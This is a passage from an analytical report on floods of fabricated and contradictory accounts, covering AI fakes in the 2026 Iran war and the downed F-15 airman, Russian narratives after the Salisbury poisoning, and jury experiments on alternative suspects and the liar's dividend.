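Professional investigators had more success with the claims they took on. *Information Manipulation During the Early Days of the War* (Factnameh, 2026) lists the verdicts that Factnameh, an Iranian fact-checking organisation based in Canada, reached in the first days. Factnameh rated 19 claims false, 13 outrageous, 11 misleading, two half true, four true and none unverifiable. The lack of unverifiable claims is encouraging, but fact-checkers choose what to check and may leave out claims they cannot settle.

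Their work still took longer. Mahsa Alimardani of WITNESS, an organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights, told the Reuters Institute that her team was receiving more requests for forensic examinations than ever before. Groups that preserve footage for possible trials now have to show that an image is not synthetic, as well as where and when it was taken. If this extra step added half an hour to each two-hour check, the team of four would clear fewer than ten items a day, and the wait after five days of flooding would grow from 7.5 to more than 10.5 days.

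Investigators also lost time for reasons unrelated to fakes. Manisha Ganguly, who leads visual forensics at the *Guardian*, told the Reuters Institute that new restrictions on commercial satellite images were significantly delaying verification. Without recent images of a site, investigators have less to check a doubtful video against.

### Genuine footage that people called fake

The best-known false alarm of the war began when viewers thought they saw six fingers on Benjamin Netanyahu's hand in a video. According to a rumour, the Israeli prime minister was dead or wounded and his government was using an AI double to hide it. One post about the fingers drew nearly five million views. Chopra reports that forensic researchers quickly explained the extra finger as a trick of the light on his palm, but few people paid attention.

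Netanyahu then published a second video from a café, in which he held up both hands. Doubters asked why his cup stayed full after a large sip. After a third video, with the US ambassador, others compared his ears with old photographs. Each new piece of genuine evidence gave the doubters more details to dispute. Netanyahu's office may have added to the doubt, because his official account had earlier posted a clip with AI-generated audio in which he seemed to speak Farsi, which he does not know.

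AI tools added to the confusion. One detection tool rated the genuine café video 96.9 per cent likely to be AI-generated, while others reached the opposite conclusion. Grok, the chatbot built into X, also labelled genuine videos of him as deepfakes, according to Brookings. When people questioned a photograph of the school in Minab, where a strike killed more than a hundred children, Grok wrongly identified it for hours as an old picture from Kabul. Journalists from several broadcasters confirmed the location using satellite images, signs on nearby buildings and eyewitness videos.

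People who want to discredit a genuine video can exploit disagreement between tools. Suppose each of ten tools wrongly flags 5 per cent of genuine videos, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one flags a particular genuine video is then about 40 per cent, and somebody can post that result and leave out the other nine. Real tools probably make some of the same mistakes, which would lower the figure. An investigator who relies on a single tool has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting each genuine video, and at the depot the only genuine video is the only recording that shows what happened.

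Other accusers did not use a real detection tool. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) describes an attempt to discredit photographs that Erfan Kouchari took of a strike in Niloofar Square, Tehran, for a state-affiliated news agency. An X user posted coloured "heatmaps" as evidence that the pictures were very likely AI-generated. Two forensic experts found that the maps did not resemble those from real detection tools, and one thought that AI had generated the maps themselves. Kouchari published his original photographs beside the edited versions and wrote that even this would not convince his accusers. A second photographer, Hamid Vakili, had photographed the same scene seconds later from another position, but few people in the dispute seem to have looked for this independent support.

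In another case, an account with a scientific-sounding name attacked a *New York Times* photograph of a crowd in Tehran. It used error level analysis, a real technique that looks for differences in compression across an image. But the account ran it on a screenshot of an Instagram post, buttons included, and a screenshot has compression marks of its own. The journalist Craig Silverman calls this sort of display "forensic cosplay". The thread drew more than 600,000 views, far more than the newspaper's correction.

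Professionals still established that the images were genuine in all of these disputes, but the disputes harmed the public's judgment and made extra work for the people who had to answer the accusations. The depot manager could use the same trick against the neighbour's video, and faking a heatmap would take him less effort than faking a convincing drone.

### When genuine footage is plentiful

An earlier round of fighting suggests that floods of fakes work best where genuine evidence is scarce. Factnameh's *The First AI War* reports that when Israeli strikes hit Tehran on 13 June 2025, Factnameh's staff expected the usual old photographs with new captions but found none. Residents had posted so much of their own footage that nobody needed old pictures. Instead, people doubted genuine images, and some claimed that a real photograph of a body in the rubble came from Syria.

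Soon after Iran retaliated with missiles, AI fakes appeared showing ruined Israeli cities, invented protests and F-35 fighter jets that Iran had supposedly shot down. Iranian officials and state media repeated the F-35 story for weeks. State television did not withdraw it until 10 July, although Factnameh had already exposed some of the pictures as fake.

Iranian authorities imposed a near-total internet shutdown from 28 February 2026, which cut connections to about 1 per cent of normal, as anlen and Alimardani note. Far fewer residents could post what they saw. For example, nobody published a real photograph of the body of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, after the strike that killed him. Soch Fact Check (2026) examined several pictures said to show it and found none authentic. At least two were AI-generated, according to ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026). The pictures did not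 delay the finding that he was dead, because Iranian state media confirmed his death the next day.

The comparison fits the probability model, in which eight genuine reports could outweigh forty scattered fakes but a single genuine report could not. The comparison is still weak evidence. Factnameh describes its staff's experience on one day without giving a count, and propagandists may have needed a few hours to respond to a surprise attack. The shutdown was also only one of several differences between the two wars. For example, image generators had improved in the meantime.

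### The missing airman

One event in the 2026 war resembled the depot case because people posted several conflicting synthetic accounts of it. On 3 April Iranian forces shot down a US F-15E fighter over Iran, and both crew members ejected. American forces rescued the pilot that day. The other man, an injured colonel, hid in the mountains while both governments searched for him.

The aircraft was relatively easy to identify. Iranian state media first called it an F-35, but photographs of wreckage and an ejection seat were already circulating. CNN found the seat consistent with an F-15E, and analysts matched the debris to the same type, as Gizmodo (2026) reported that day. Other posts used video game footage to show the plane coming down.

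The fate of the crew was harder to establish. On the first day, a TikTok user posted an AI-generated video of two men parachuting down. Thompson (2026) exposed it with a detection tool in *Fake Video Shows Crewmembers Parachuting After Ejecting From U.S. F-15 Fighter Jet*. Other posts claimed that Iranian forces had captured an American. One clip came from the 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan, and The Aviationist (2026) reported that it was exposed on the first day. Another showed a parachutist landing among soldiers, and some posts of it gained more than two million views.

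iVerify Pakistan's *Viral video does not show Iranian soldiers capturing US pilot* (2026) took that second clip apart on 6 April, two days after it began to spread. A reverse image search led to a Libyan news outlet, which had posted the video on 2 March, a month before the crash. It showed a Libyan soldier making a jump with a broken leg, and the same holes were visible in the parachute in both versions.

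AI-generated pictures of a captive followed on 5 April. One showed a blindfolded man in a flight suit among Iranian officers, according to Misbar's *AI-Generated Image Does Not Show U.S. Pilot Captured by Iranian Revolutionary Guard* (2026). In *FAKE Image Shows 'Captured' American In Iran Wearing Authentic U.S. Military Uniform*, Payne (2026) traced another to Google's tools using SynthID, an invisible watermark Google adds to images its generators make.

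On the same day, people shared pictures that showed the opposite. The most popular showed the colonel smiling in an aircraft with an American flag. The governor of Texas and a member of Congress reposted it, then deleted their posts. Briceño (2026), in *These photos of F-15 airmen being rescued from Iran aren't real*, found an extra finger and shoulder flags in the wrong place, and reported that a detection tool had rated the image as probably made by OpenAI's image generator.

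For about two days, it was unclear what had happened to the colonel. President Trump announced the rescue early on Sunday 5 April, and Lee and Toropin (2026) reported it for the Associated Press at 12:30 a.m. Washington time in *U.S. airman from F-15 shot down by Iran has been rescued*. US Central Command then confirmed that its forces had rescued both men. The answer came from an official announcement, not from comparing the pictures. Exposing a fake picture of his capture did not rule out that Iran held him, and exposing the fake picture of him smiling did not show that the rescue had failed, because the rescue it depicted was real.

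The fakes probably had little to do with the two-day delay. The White House and the Pentagon refused to discuss the crash publicly for well over 24 hours to protect the search, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026), and the CIA was spreading a false story of its own. The smiling-colonel picture appeared hours after the announcement, so it could not have contributed to the delay. Fact Crescendo's *Iran Did Not Capture a U.S. Soldier After Downing a U.S. Jet* (2026) suggests that the lack of news about the missing man may instead have encouraged the capture stories.

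There is also no sign that one author planned these posts, which came from many accounts, some hostile to the US and some celebrating the rescue. Several fact-checking organisations each spent time on similar pictures of captives, the same kind of duplicated effort that CheckFirst and Reset Tech found in Operation Overload. A more important difference from the depot case than the number of fakes is that the US government knew what had happened to its airman and wanted to announce it once he was safe. At the depot, the person who knows why the pump house exploded is the manager, who is paying for the flood of fakes.

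## Did contradictory state stories defeat the Salisbury investigation?

In March 2018, somebody tried to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, with a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. The people who knew most about the attack wanted to hide the truth, unlike the US government in the case of its missing airman. Russia denied any part in it, and news outlets linked to the Russian state published dozens of explanations, some of which contradicted each other. British investigators still worked out who had done it, mostly from physical evidence and camera footage.

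### The firehose of falsehood

The best-known description of this style of propaganda is *The Russian "Firehose of Falsehood" Propaganda Model* (2016), by Christopher Paul and Miriam Matthews of RAND. It lists four features: the propagandists put out a lot of material through many channels, they do so quickly and repetitively, they do not care whether it is true, and they do not care whether their stories agree with one another.

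Paul and Matthews used psychology to explain why this might work. People tend to find a claim more persuasive when several sources make it. In a talk that RAND reported, Paul added that nothing persuades people more than hearing something from someone like themselves. Speed helps because people are slow to give up the first version they accept, and repetition helps because a familiar statement seems truer. Being false weakens propaganda less than one might expect, since people with too much to read often judge truth badly and rely on signs such as whether a page looks like news.

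Inconsistency is harder to explain, because a witness who keeps changing his story usually loses credibility. Paul and Matthews thought the other features could make up for the loss. Viewers who see a new explanation on a professional-looking channel may judge it on its own merits and give little weight to what the channel told them the day before. Paul thought contradiction was useful for distracting people as well as for testing rumours. He argued that if most sources come to deserve distrust, people will also discount the few that don't.

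Some of these claims have better support than others. Experiments have repeatedly shown that people rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen it before. But these experiments repeat a single claim, and related work on multiple sources mostly concerns several arguments for the same conclusion, so both are better evidence about coordinated fakes than about a flood of conflicting ones. The claim that inconsistency need not reduce credibility is an inference from findings like these. Paul and Matthews were also trying to explain the success of Russian propaganda, which they assumed and did not measure.

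### What the 138 narratives were

Skripal and his daughter Yulia collapsed on a bench in the centre of Salisbury on 4 March 2018. Both survived after long hospital treatment. On 12 March Prime Minister Theresa May told Parliament that the poison was a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union, and accused Russia.

For *Weaponising news*, Ramsay and Robertshaw of King's College London collected everything that the Russian outlets RT and Sputnik published in English during the four weeks from that Sunday. They found 735 articles that mentioned the poisoning, about 26 a day, and counted 138 narratives in them. Output rose when Western governments acted. The two outlets ran 40 of the articles in the first week and 241 in the week of May's speech, and eleven new stories about Novichok appeared within two days of the speech.

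The researchers counted a statement as a narrative if it coherently explained how the poisoning happened, or the motives of anyone involved in it or its aftermath. They excluded bare denials that Russia was responsible but included the claim that Britain had no evidence. They read the articles in date order and added a narrative to the list only if no existing entry covered it.

| Subject of the narratives | Narratives | Times they appeared |
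|---|---|---|
| Why Britain and its allies responded as they did | 32 | 618 |
| Russia's own response | 11 | 358 |
| Statements by Western governments and other critics of Russia | 11 | 267 |
| The origin and use of the Novichok | 20 | 128 |
| Geopolitical motives and the risk of conflict | 26 | 93 |
| Conspiracy theories | 7 | 46 |
| Politics inside Western countries | 15 | 44 |
| What happened to the Skripals | 16 | 33 |

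Only some of the narratives on this list were part of a flood of conflicting accounts. Eleven came mainly from Russia's accusers. One of these, that Russia was responsible, was the second most common of all because Sputnik often repeated the accusation to rebut it. Another 73 concerned the motives of Western governments, and many of those are compatible. For example, a government could dislike Russia, respond in haste and also welcome a distraction from Brexit.

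The sharpest contradictions were about the poison and the Skripals. The two outlets published claims that the Novichok programme had never existed and that Russia had destroyed all its Novichok. They also published claims that the poison might have come from Iran, the United States or Porton Down, the British military research site near Salisbury, and that it was not Novichok at all. Alexander Mikhailov, a former general in Russia's security service, the FSB, supplied six narratives in two articles, including that Russia would not have been so incompetent and that the poisoning had never happened.

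Most of these stories were also rare. RT and Sputnik published 57 of the 138 narratives in only one article each. By contrast, 248 articles carried the claim that Russia was offering to cooperate and the West was refusing, and 182 carried the claim that nobody had evidence against Russia. The campaign therefore looked more like one steady message accompanied by many rarely repeated alternatives. These alternatives gave different accounts of who had poisoned the Skripals, but in most of them it was not the Russian state.

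Sergey Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, complained in March 2018 that the British were treating any statement by anybody with a Russian passport as Moscow's official theory. He had a point, since 135 of the 215 sources that Ramsay and Robertshaw recorded were not Russian. But Russian ministers, diplomats and government bodies accounted for about a third of the 1,587 appearances in the table, and unattributed text by RT and Sputnik accounted for more than a fifth. Officials also promoted some of the wilder theories. Vladimir Ermakov, who headed the foreign ministry's arms control department, most often argued that the British authorities had poisoned the Skripals.

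### Who paid attention

Ramsay and Robertshaw also checked which Russian quotations reached British news sites. The sites quoted senior officials, especially when their remarks were rude. Twenty British articles quoted the foreign ministry's spokeswoman calling the debate in Parliament a circus show. Less prominent commentators from RT and Sputnik hardly appeared in the British press. Only one of the 15 RT and Sputnik columnists was quoted, in one article. The researchers concluded that the two outlets were probably not making a concerted effort to influence British media.

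In a second poisoning, on 30 June 2018, Dawn Sturgess and her partner, Charlie Rowley, fell gravely ill in Amesbury, about seven miles from Salisbury, after handling a perfume bottle that contained Novichok. Sturgess died on 8 July. *#PutinAtWar*, by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, lists twelve theories that RT, a Russian embassy, pro-Kremlin accounts and conspiracy sites spread in the days after the police announced that the poison was Novichok. Some blamed Porton Down, and others blamed Western intelligence services or Ukraine. One claimed that the motive was to spoil a summit between Presidents Trump and Putin.

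Over seven days, articles containing the words "Novichok" or "Amesbury" drew more than 200,000 likes and shares. The BBC received more than half of these, while RT and Sputnik together received only 16,000, about 8 per cent. Four of the twelve most-shared articles came from pro-Kremlin sites, but only one of those four promoted a theory, the one about Porton Down.

These figures are weak evidence that the theories failed. People can share an article to mock it, or believe a rumour without sharing it, so a survey would be needed to find out whom they blamed. DFRLab had reported that pro-Kremlin stories dominated online discussion of the Skripals, so the contradictory stories may have done better in March than in July. DFRLab attributed the change to mainstream news organisations' heavy coverage of Amesbury. That explanation resembles the one for Tehran in 2025, but DFRLab did not test it.

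### What the police had

Lord Hughes, a retired Supreme Court judge, later led a public inquiry into both poisonings. His *Report into the death of Dawn Sturgess* (Hughes, 2025) describes an investigation that depended very little on anyone's account. Scientists at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) identified Novichok in samples from the patients. Independent laboratories confirmed this for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the international ban.

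Swabs from Skripal's house then helped to date the attack. On the Saturday evening he had used the television remote control, switched on his bedside light and carried his daughter's suitcase upstairs. None of these had Novichok on them, and a friend who had touched the front-door handle that evening never fell ill. But the outside handle was heavily contaminated, so the attacker must have put the poison there between Saturday evening and about half past one on Sunday afternoon, when the Skripals left for the city centre.

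Cameras had recorded two Russian visitors, travelling as Alexander Petrov and Ruslan Boshirov, close to the house on both days. Around midday on the Sunday, they were off camera for 16 minutes, which gave them time to reach the door. Scientists also found traces of the same Novichok in the London hotel room the men had left that morning and never returned to. The men had no plausible way to pick it up by accident, so the traces linked them to the poison before it reached the door.

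By September 2018 the police had named the two men as suspects. About two weeks later Bellingcat, a group of open-source investigative journalists, identified them as agents of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. According to The New Times, their real surnames are Mishkin and Chepiga, and the real surname of a third man, who travelled as Sergey Fedotov, is Sergeev.

On 13 September RT broadcast an interview in which Petrov and Boshirov said that these were their real names, that they had come as tourists, and that snow and sleet had cut short their visits to Salisbury. The story fitted much of what the police had published by then. But the police had not yet published the men's routes, which cameras showed included four separate trips towards Skripal's neighbourhood, each starting in the opposite direction from the city centre. The men also claimed to run a small business together,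 which did not match the employment records in their visa applications.

The interview included a failed attempt to make genuine evidence look fake. Russian officials had already argued that the police must have forged two airport pictures, because each man appeared in the same corridor at the same moment. The pair told RT that they always went through customs together. They had actually walked through adjacent lanes, which explains the pictures, and Hughes counted their claim as another falsehood. He doubted that the men or their superiors had ever expected people to believe the interview, and thought it was probably a formal denial for public purposes.

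Unlike vague insinuations, a story with places and times helps investigators because it can be compared with records its authors have not seen, provided the investigators have kept some back.

### How the inquiry dealt with the rival explanations

The Russian embassy in London later set out its objections in a series of documents with titles such as *Salisbury: Unanswered Questions*. By then the many explanations had narrowed to one main accusation, that the British authorities had staged the attack to discredit Russia. Hughes answered ten of the embassy's supporting points in detail.

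Some of the Russian claims were simple mistakes. The embassy insisted that a security camera must have recorded Skripal's house, but there was no camera there. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, had claimed that a laboratory found a chemical unknown in Russian nerve agents, but Hughes found that he had misunderstood the presence of a tracking substance that the OPCW includes in what it sends to laboratories. Other claims were sound. Hughes accepted the embassy's complaint that Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, had misrepresented remarks by Putin about traitors, but added that this had no bearing on who had poisoned the Skripals.

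Hughes then considered what staging the attack would have required. British officials would have had to choose Skripal as the target after the two Russians bought tickets to Salisbury on the Saturday, and prepare the attack at once, since nobody could know that the men would return the next day. Yet the poison was put on the door on the Sunday. The men would also have had to walk into Skripal's neighbourhood four times of their own accord. Hughes wrote that he was "sure" the attack had not been staged, and he used that word only for facts proved beyond reasonable doubt.

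This argument ruled out every version in which British officials arranged the poisoning, whatever their alleged motive, so he did not have to examine each theory separately. Many of the narratives about Western motives needed no answer because they concerned what governments did after the attack. The chapter on alternative explanations fills only nine of the report's more than 170 pages, and it discusses other theories in the media in a single paragraph.

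### Which harms occurred

The stories did not lead the inquiry to a wrong finding or stop it from reaching a correct one. Hughes was sure that Petrov and Boshirov had attacked Skripal, and that they had caused Sturgess's death by leaving the bottle behind. He also concluded that Putin must have approved the attack, though this conclusion depended partly on expert evidence about how the Russian state makes decisions and is harder to check than a swab result. No criminal court has tried the case because, according to Temple Garden Chambers' *Dawn Sturgess Inquiry report published* (2025), the three suspects are in Russia, which refuses to extradite them.

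The inquiry's report appeared in December 2025, more than seven years after Sturgess died, but the delay had causes other than the conflicting stories. A coroner could not consider secret intelligence, so the government had to replace the inquest with a public inquiry, whose first chair then left to run another. The police had identified their main suspects within about six months of the attack on the Skripals. Governments also acted while RT and Sputnik were publishing most heavily. Russia's accusers eventually expelled 153 Russian diplomats from 28 countries, although some European governments declined to join them.

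The inquiry lost the chance to question one witness, though the investigators did not discard genuine evidence. Alison McCourt, the British Army's chief nursing officer, happened to be in Salisbury with her family and went to help the Skripals. The Russian embassy called her presence an "extraordinary coincidence", but Hughes found nothing odd about it because she lived nearby. The publicity about her, together with injuries that she and her daughter suffered that day, did lasting damage to the family's health. It is impossible to say how much the Russian insinuations contributed, because the publicity also followed her daughter's nomination for an award. Hughes excused her from giving evidence in person after doctors warned that it could harm her further. Accusations of staging can add to the burden on a real witness even when the person deciding the facts rejects them.

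Hughes thought one or two of the Russian claims were plainly meant to make Britain reveal secret intelligence, and he dealt with those in closed hearings.

### An honest witness with several stories

Conflicting accounts did keep the inquiry from establishing where Charlie Rowley found the perfume bottle he gave Sturgess, but they came from Rowley himself, who was trying to help. He first told the police that he had found it on the ground, in either Salisbury or Amesbury. Over the following weeks he suggested that he had picked it up on the way to a pharmacy, taken it from a bin near some charity shops, or dropped it from his own pocket and picked it up again. He later remembered reaching so deep into a large bin that his legs were in the air. At times he believed that a friend had poisoned him. Hughes put this down to addiction, grief and perhaps the poison itself, and concluded that Rowley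 was unknowingly creating false memories.

Hughes believed Rowley's account of how Sturgess came to touch the poison. Rowley said he opened the box with a kitchen knife, spilled liquid on his hands and washed it off, and that Sturgess rubbed some into her wrists. The knife had Novichok on it, and the condition of the box fitted his description. An expert confirmed that washing quickly could explain why he fell ill hours after she did.

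No comparable evidence showed where Rowley had found the bottle, so Hughes had to reason from other facts. The men had left for Moscow on 4 March, and the city's bins were emptied at least once a week, so the bottle had probably not lain in one until June. Hughes decided that Rowley had more likely found it within days of the attack and forgotten about it. The exact place remains unknown. Hughes treated the two sets of contradictory stories very differently because he had independent evidence to test only one of them.

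Salisbury is a limited guide to how a flood of synthetic accounts would affect an investigation. Most of the stories were assertions in articles and interviews, with no forged evidence to authenticate. The police also had a poison that chemists could identify, traces of it in several places and a large amount of camera footage. Someone using today's generators could forge the recording that the embassy complained was missing, perhaps showing a stranger at Skripal's door on the Saturday. The clean swabs from inside the house would contradict it. A clip of somebody leaving a perfume box on a Salisbury pavement in June would be much harder to disprove, because it would contradict little except Hughes's reasoning about when Rowley found the box.

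## Does adding more false stories sway the people who judge them?

Lord Hughes could reject dozens of rival explanations for the Salisbury poisoning because he could test them against laboratory results and camera footage. Jurors often have much less evidence and may have to weigh stories that nobody can disprove.

In *This Other Dude Did It!*, Tenney, Cleary and Spellman (2009) tested what happens when a defence lawyer offers jurors one or several alternative stories of a crime. They gave 253 college students the transcript of an invented trial of Richard Wilson for murdering his wife, Laura. Fingerprints on the weapon, a history of domestic violence and no sign of a break-in point to him, but nobody saw the killing. In the basic version, his lawyer disputes each piece of evidence and argues that the prosecution has not proved its case. In the other versions, the lawyer also accuses one,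 two or three of the witnesses. One of them is Laura's stepbrother, a frequent gambler who did not get along with her and stands to gain most from his mother's will now that Laura is dead.

When Wilson was the only suspect, 73 per cent of the students found him guilty, compared with 35 per cent when there was one alternative suspect. Adding a second and third alternative suspect lowered every measure of guilt slightly, but the changes were not statistically significant. The accusations against the others helped Wilson even though the students still thought he was the most likely to be guilty.

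If this carries over to the depot, one plausible drone story would give the manager most of what he could hope for at trial, and the next two would add little. But the experiment was small. If 60 students read each of two versions, chance could easily make their conviction rates differ by ten or fifteen points, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect of the extra suspects. It also stopped at three suspects, and the students read a lawyer's accusations without any forged video to support them. They knew one lawyer made all the accusations, whereas sixty clips from sixty accounts would seem to come from different people.

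### Why extra suspects added so little

Tenney and colleagues offer two explanations. One draws on the story model of the psychologists Pennington and Hastie, in which jurors work out a story of the crime and match it to a verdict. Jurors who hear several stories that fit "not guilty" may pick the best one and compare only that with the prosecution's, so the rest would make no difference. The other explanation is that naming one alternative suspect already raises the possibility that someone else did it, and naming more adds little.

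The two explanations give the manager different reasons to make more than one fake. If jurors look only at the best alternative, he could try many stories to find the one people like, as Paul thought Russian propagandists did after the downing of MH17. Stanley Brodsky, a psychologist and trial consultant who responded to the experiment, described defence teams doing something similar in private. They think of dozens of explanations, check them and keep two or three.

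If jurors respond to the type of explanation, the variety of stories should matter more than their number. Tenney and colleagues suggested that a lawyer might do better by arguing that a death could also have been an accident or a suicide than by naming another killer, but they did not test this. The manager's flood of stories varies in this way, since some blame drones or masked men and others blame lightning or a careless driver.

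Any of these stories may be less useful to him because his job was to keep the pump safe. Julie Blackman, another trial consultant, replied that blaming someone else suits a whodunnit, but that jurors may resent it from a defendant with special responsibility for what happened, such as a senior executive. That is a practitioner's judgment, but it fits his case.

### Should a new suspect change a juror's mind?

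The fall from 73 to 35 per cent looks large for an accusation that nobody believed. Whether it was reasonable depends on how likely the students already thought it was that somebody else had killed Laura.

Hahn and Hartmann (2020) consider a simpler case in *Reasonable Doubt and Alternative Hypotheses*. The police have good evidence that Alice committed a murder. Her lawyer does not challenge that evidence but points to her neighbour Jane, whom the police had seen no reason to investigate. Like Alice, Jane could get into the shed where the killer found the weapon, but nothing else connects her with the crime. Their Bayesian analysis, which treats belief as a probability updated with new information, identifies conditions in which learning about Jane should matter more or less.

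The effect of learning about Jane can depend heavily on what a juror already assumed. Suppose the other evidence makes Alice nine times as likely to be the killer as each other person with access to the shed. A juror who thought only Alice had access was certain of her guilt, and learning about Jane lowers the probability to 90 per cent. A juror who assumed that four neighbours also had access already put it at 9 in 13, or about 69 per cent, and learning about Jane changes nothing if she is one of the four.

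Jellema (2022), in *Reasonable Doubt from Unconceived Alternatives*, sets out the general problem. Suppose a juror has thought of n explanations, H1 to Hn, for the evidence E. There may be others, so the juror adds a catch-all, Hc, which is the hypothesis that none of the n is true. By Bayes' formula, the probability of the prosecution's story, H1, is then:

P(H1 given E) = P(E given H1) × P(H1) / P(E)

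Here P(E) is the sum of P(E given H) × P(H) over H1 to Hn and the catch-all. When somebody names a new suspect, the usual method, called "shaving off", takes the new suspect's probability out of the catch-all and leaves everything else unchanged.

If a juror in the Wilson trial gave the husband 95 per cent and "somebody else" 5 per cent, shaving off would give the stepbrother part of that 5 per cent and leave the husband at 95. Sixty suspects would likewise have to share the 5 per cent. But the stepbrother's debts and inheritance might persuade the juror that 5 per cent was too low. In the right-hand column below, the juror considers each new suspect a fifth as likely as the husband and keeps the original 5 per cent for people nobody has named.

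| Other suspects named | Husband's probability if they share the 5 per cent | Husband's probability if each adds to it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 95% |
| One | 95% | 80% |
| Two | 95% | 69% |
| Three | 95% | 61% |

Neither column matches the experiment, in which the first suspect had a large effect and the next two had hardly any. A juror who had to be 90 per cent sure before convicting would behave as the students did, since one suspect would be enough for an acquittal and more would not change it. But then the students' ratings of how likely the defendant was to be guilty should have kept falling, and they fell only slightly.

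A different account of criminal proof fits better. Jellema describes the view of the legal scholars Pardo and Allen that a court should convict only if there is a plausible explanation consistent with guilt and none consistent with innocence. Under that rule, one plausible story of innocence is enough for an acquittal, even if it is less likely than the prosecution's, and a second changes nothing. By this test, students who thought the husband was probably guilty but acquitted him had a good reason.

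The rule also explains why naming a suspect works better than a general plea that the prosecution might be wrong. Jellema takes an example from the philosopher Dellsén, in which you come home to a broken lock, overturned furniture and missing valuables. "Somebody broke in" explains the mess. Even a story about dancing aliens explains it better than "something else happened", which does not explain it at all. Jellema argues that people who compare explanations cannot give proper weight to a possibility nobody has described. A forger can exploit this by describing a false one.

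Jellema argues that an unnamed possibility creates reasonable doubt only if a juror has good grounds for suspecting that a plausible explanation is missing, for instance because the police looked at only one suspect, or because every story presented has gaps. If investigators have shown that sixty contradictory clips are fabricated, the clips are evidence that somebody is inventing stories. They don't make it more likely that a true explanation is missing, even though their contradictions may suggest that nobody knows what happened.

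### When weak stories help the other side

The three-suspect version gave a slight hint that too many stories can backfire. Some students seemed to read them as a sign of desperation, although the effect was too small to show up in the verdicts. Tenney and colleagues had reason to expect this, citing McKenzie, Lee and Chen (2002), who suggested that a weak defence can make people more confident in the prosecution's case because they think the defence would have offered something better if it could.

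That inference can be sound. Suppose lawyers for innocent defendants can offer a strong alternative story in 60 per cent of cases, and lawyers for guilty ones in 30 per cent. A weak story comes from the other 40 per cent of innocent defendants and 70 per cent of guilty ones, so it is 1.75 times as probable if the defendant is guilty. A juror who was 80 per cent sure of guilt should be about 88 per cent sure after hearing a weak story. At the depot, the inference would work only if the jurors connected the poor clips with the manager. If they believed that strangers had posted the clips, they could learn nothing from them about how strong his defence was.

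Windschitl and Chambers (2004) describe a "dud-alternative" effect, which is harder to justify. Adding implausible alternatives can make people judge the main possibility more likely, although the additions cannot raise its actual chances. It may look better by comparison. If jurors treat the sixty stories this way, the crude ones would strengthen whichever account jurors already find most believable. That would help the prosecution if they favour the pump, and the manager if they favour the drone.

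Blatantly false stories can also make moderately plausible ones easier to believe. Scientific American's *How Blatantly False Headlines Can Distort What We Believe In* describes five experiments that Reed Orchinik of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his colleagues ran with nearly 5,500 Americans. In one, participants rated how believable they found 60 invented headlines, drawn from a set of 300 with low, moderate or high implausibility. In another, participants judged whether real headlines that Snopes had checked were true or false. In two more, participants simply read a long list of headlines, as if scrolling through social media, before they judged a shorter list.

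In each experiment, some participants saw a stream of headlines, 58 to 80 per cent of which were outlandish or false. One example, from a satirical site, was that the broadcaster Tucker Carlson might have to sell his bow ties. Participants who saw these streams were more likely to believe unrelated, less extreme falsehoods, whether they described themselves as liberal or conservative. They also found plausible headlines in general more believable.

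The manager could try to use this effect by surrounding his drone clip with nonsense. If 45 of the 61 accounts of the explosion were absurd, the share would be 74 per cent, within the range the researchers used. But the neighbour's video is also plausible, so it would seem truer too. If both accounts gained equally, a juror would be no better able to choose between them. The experiments also used unrelated headlines, which can all be true together, whereas believing the drone account means rejecting the pump account. The effect might not hold for accounts that contradict each other.

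### Two sources that disagree

A flood of good fakes would leave investigators with several accounts that look equally sound but cannot all be right, which is harder to judge than a strong case with weak rivals. Psychologists have examined a mild version of this problem by telling people about two scientific studies of the same question, such as whether video games make players aggressive. The first study always found an effect, while the second found the same effect, no effect or the opposite effect.

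People who read about two studies with opposite results thought we had learned less from them than people who read about matching results did. In one experiment with 885 Americans, the average rating was 2.38 for opposite results and 2.66 for matching ones, on a scale from 1 ("we know less") to 3 ("we know more"). Readers also thought that contradictory studies brought us less close to the truth. Explaining how the two studies' methods differed did not help, nor did doubling the number of participants in a follow-up study that failed to find the effect.

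Eminent American scientists reacted in the same direction, though less strongly when they judged a follow-up study that found nothing. Conflicting results mostly moved them from saying "we know more" to saying "we know the same", while members of the public were more likely to say that we know less. Trained investigators might have a similar advantage over jurors. But these participants had no reason to suspect that any study was forged, and they never had to reconcile more than two results.

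Conflicting information can also improve judgment. In an older experiment, people who read both sides' arguments in a jury trial predicted its outcome more accurately, but less confidently, than people who read only one side's. They were more accurate because they read two genuine sets of arguments, though, and a forger's contradictions contain no such information.

None of these experiments varied the number of false accounts and their consistency separately, as a direct comparison would require. An experiment could show four groups of mock jurors the neighbour's video, either alone or with one drone clip, twenty clips that all show a drone, or twenty clips that contradict one another. Jurors would then give a verdict on the manager, name the cause of the explosion and say whether they thought the neighbour's video was genuine. If one method cut the conviction rate to 35 per cent and another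 cut it to 25, the experiment would need about 330 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

### Calling genuine evidence fake

The manager can also claim that the video is fake. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested this kind of denial in five experiments with 15,287 American adults between 2021 and 2022. Participants learned about a real but embarrassing statement by one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, either from a written report or, in two of the experiments, from a video. Some then read an invented response in which the politician called the story false. In one version, the politician also said that nobody can know what is true any more, and in another, the politician blamed opponents and the media.

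After a written report, the claim of general uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations on average compared with saying nothing, and the attack on opponents raised it by 0.21. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and effects of about 0.2 count as medium-sized in this field. In the first experiment, the share of people who opposed the politician fell from 44 per cent to between 32 and 34 per cent. Even supporters of the other party became somewhat more favourable.

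Denials worked less well against video. The claim of general uncertainty did not significantly help politicians caught on video, and the attack on opponents helped in only one of two experiments, by 0.14 standard deviations. That was the later experiment, in November 2022. Between the two, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22 to 8 per cent. The researchers could not determine why the results differed, because the later experiment also took place just after an election and recruited people through a different company. Cheap generators have since let almost anyone make convincing video, so denials may well work better now. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) describe the earlier evidence on video as inconclusive.

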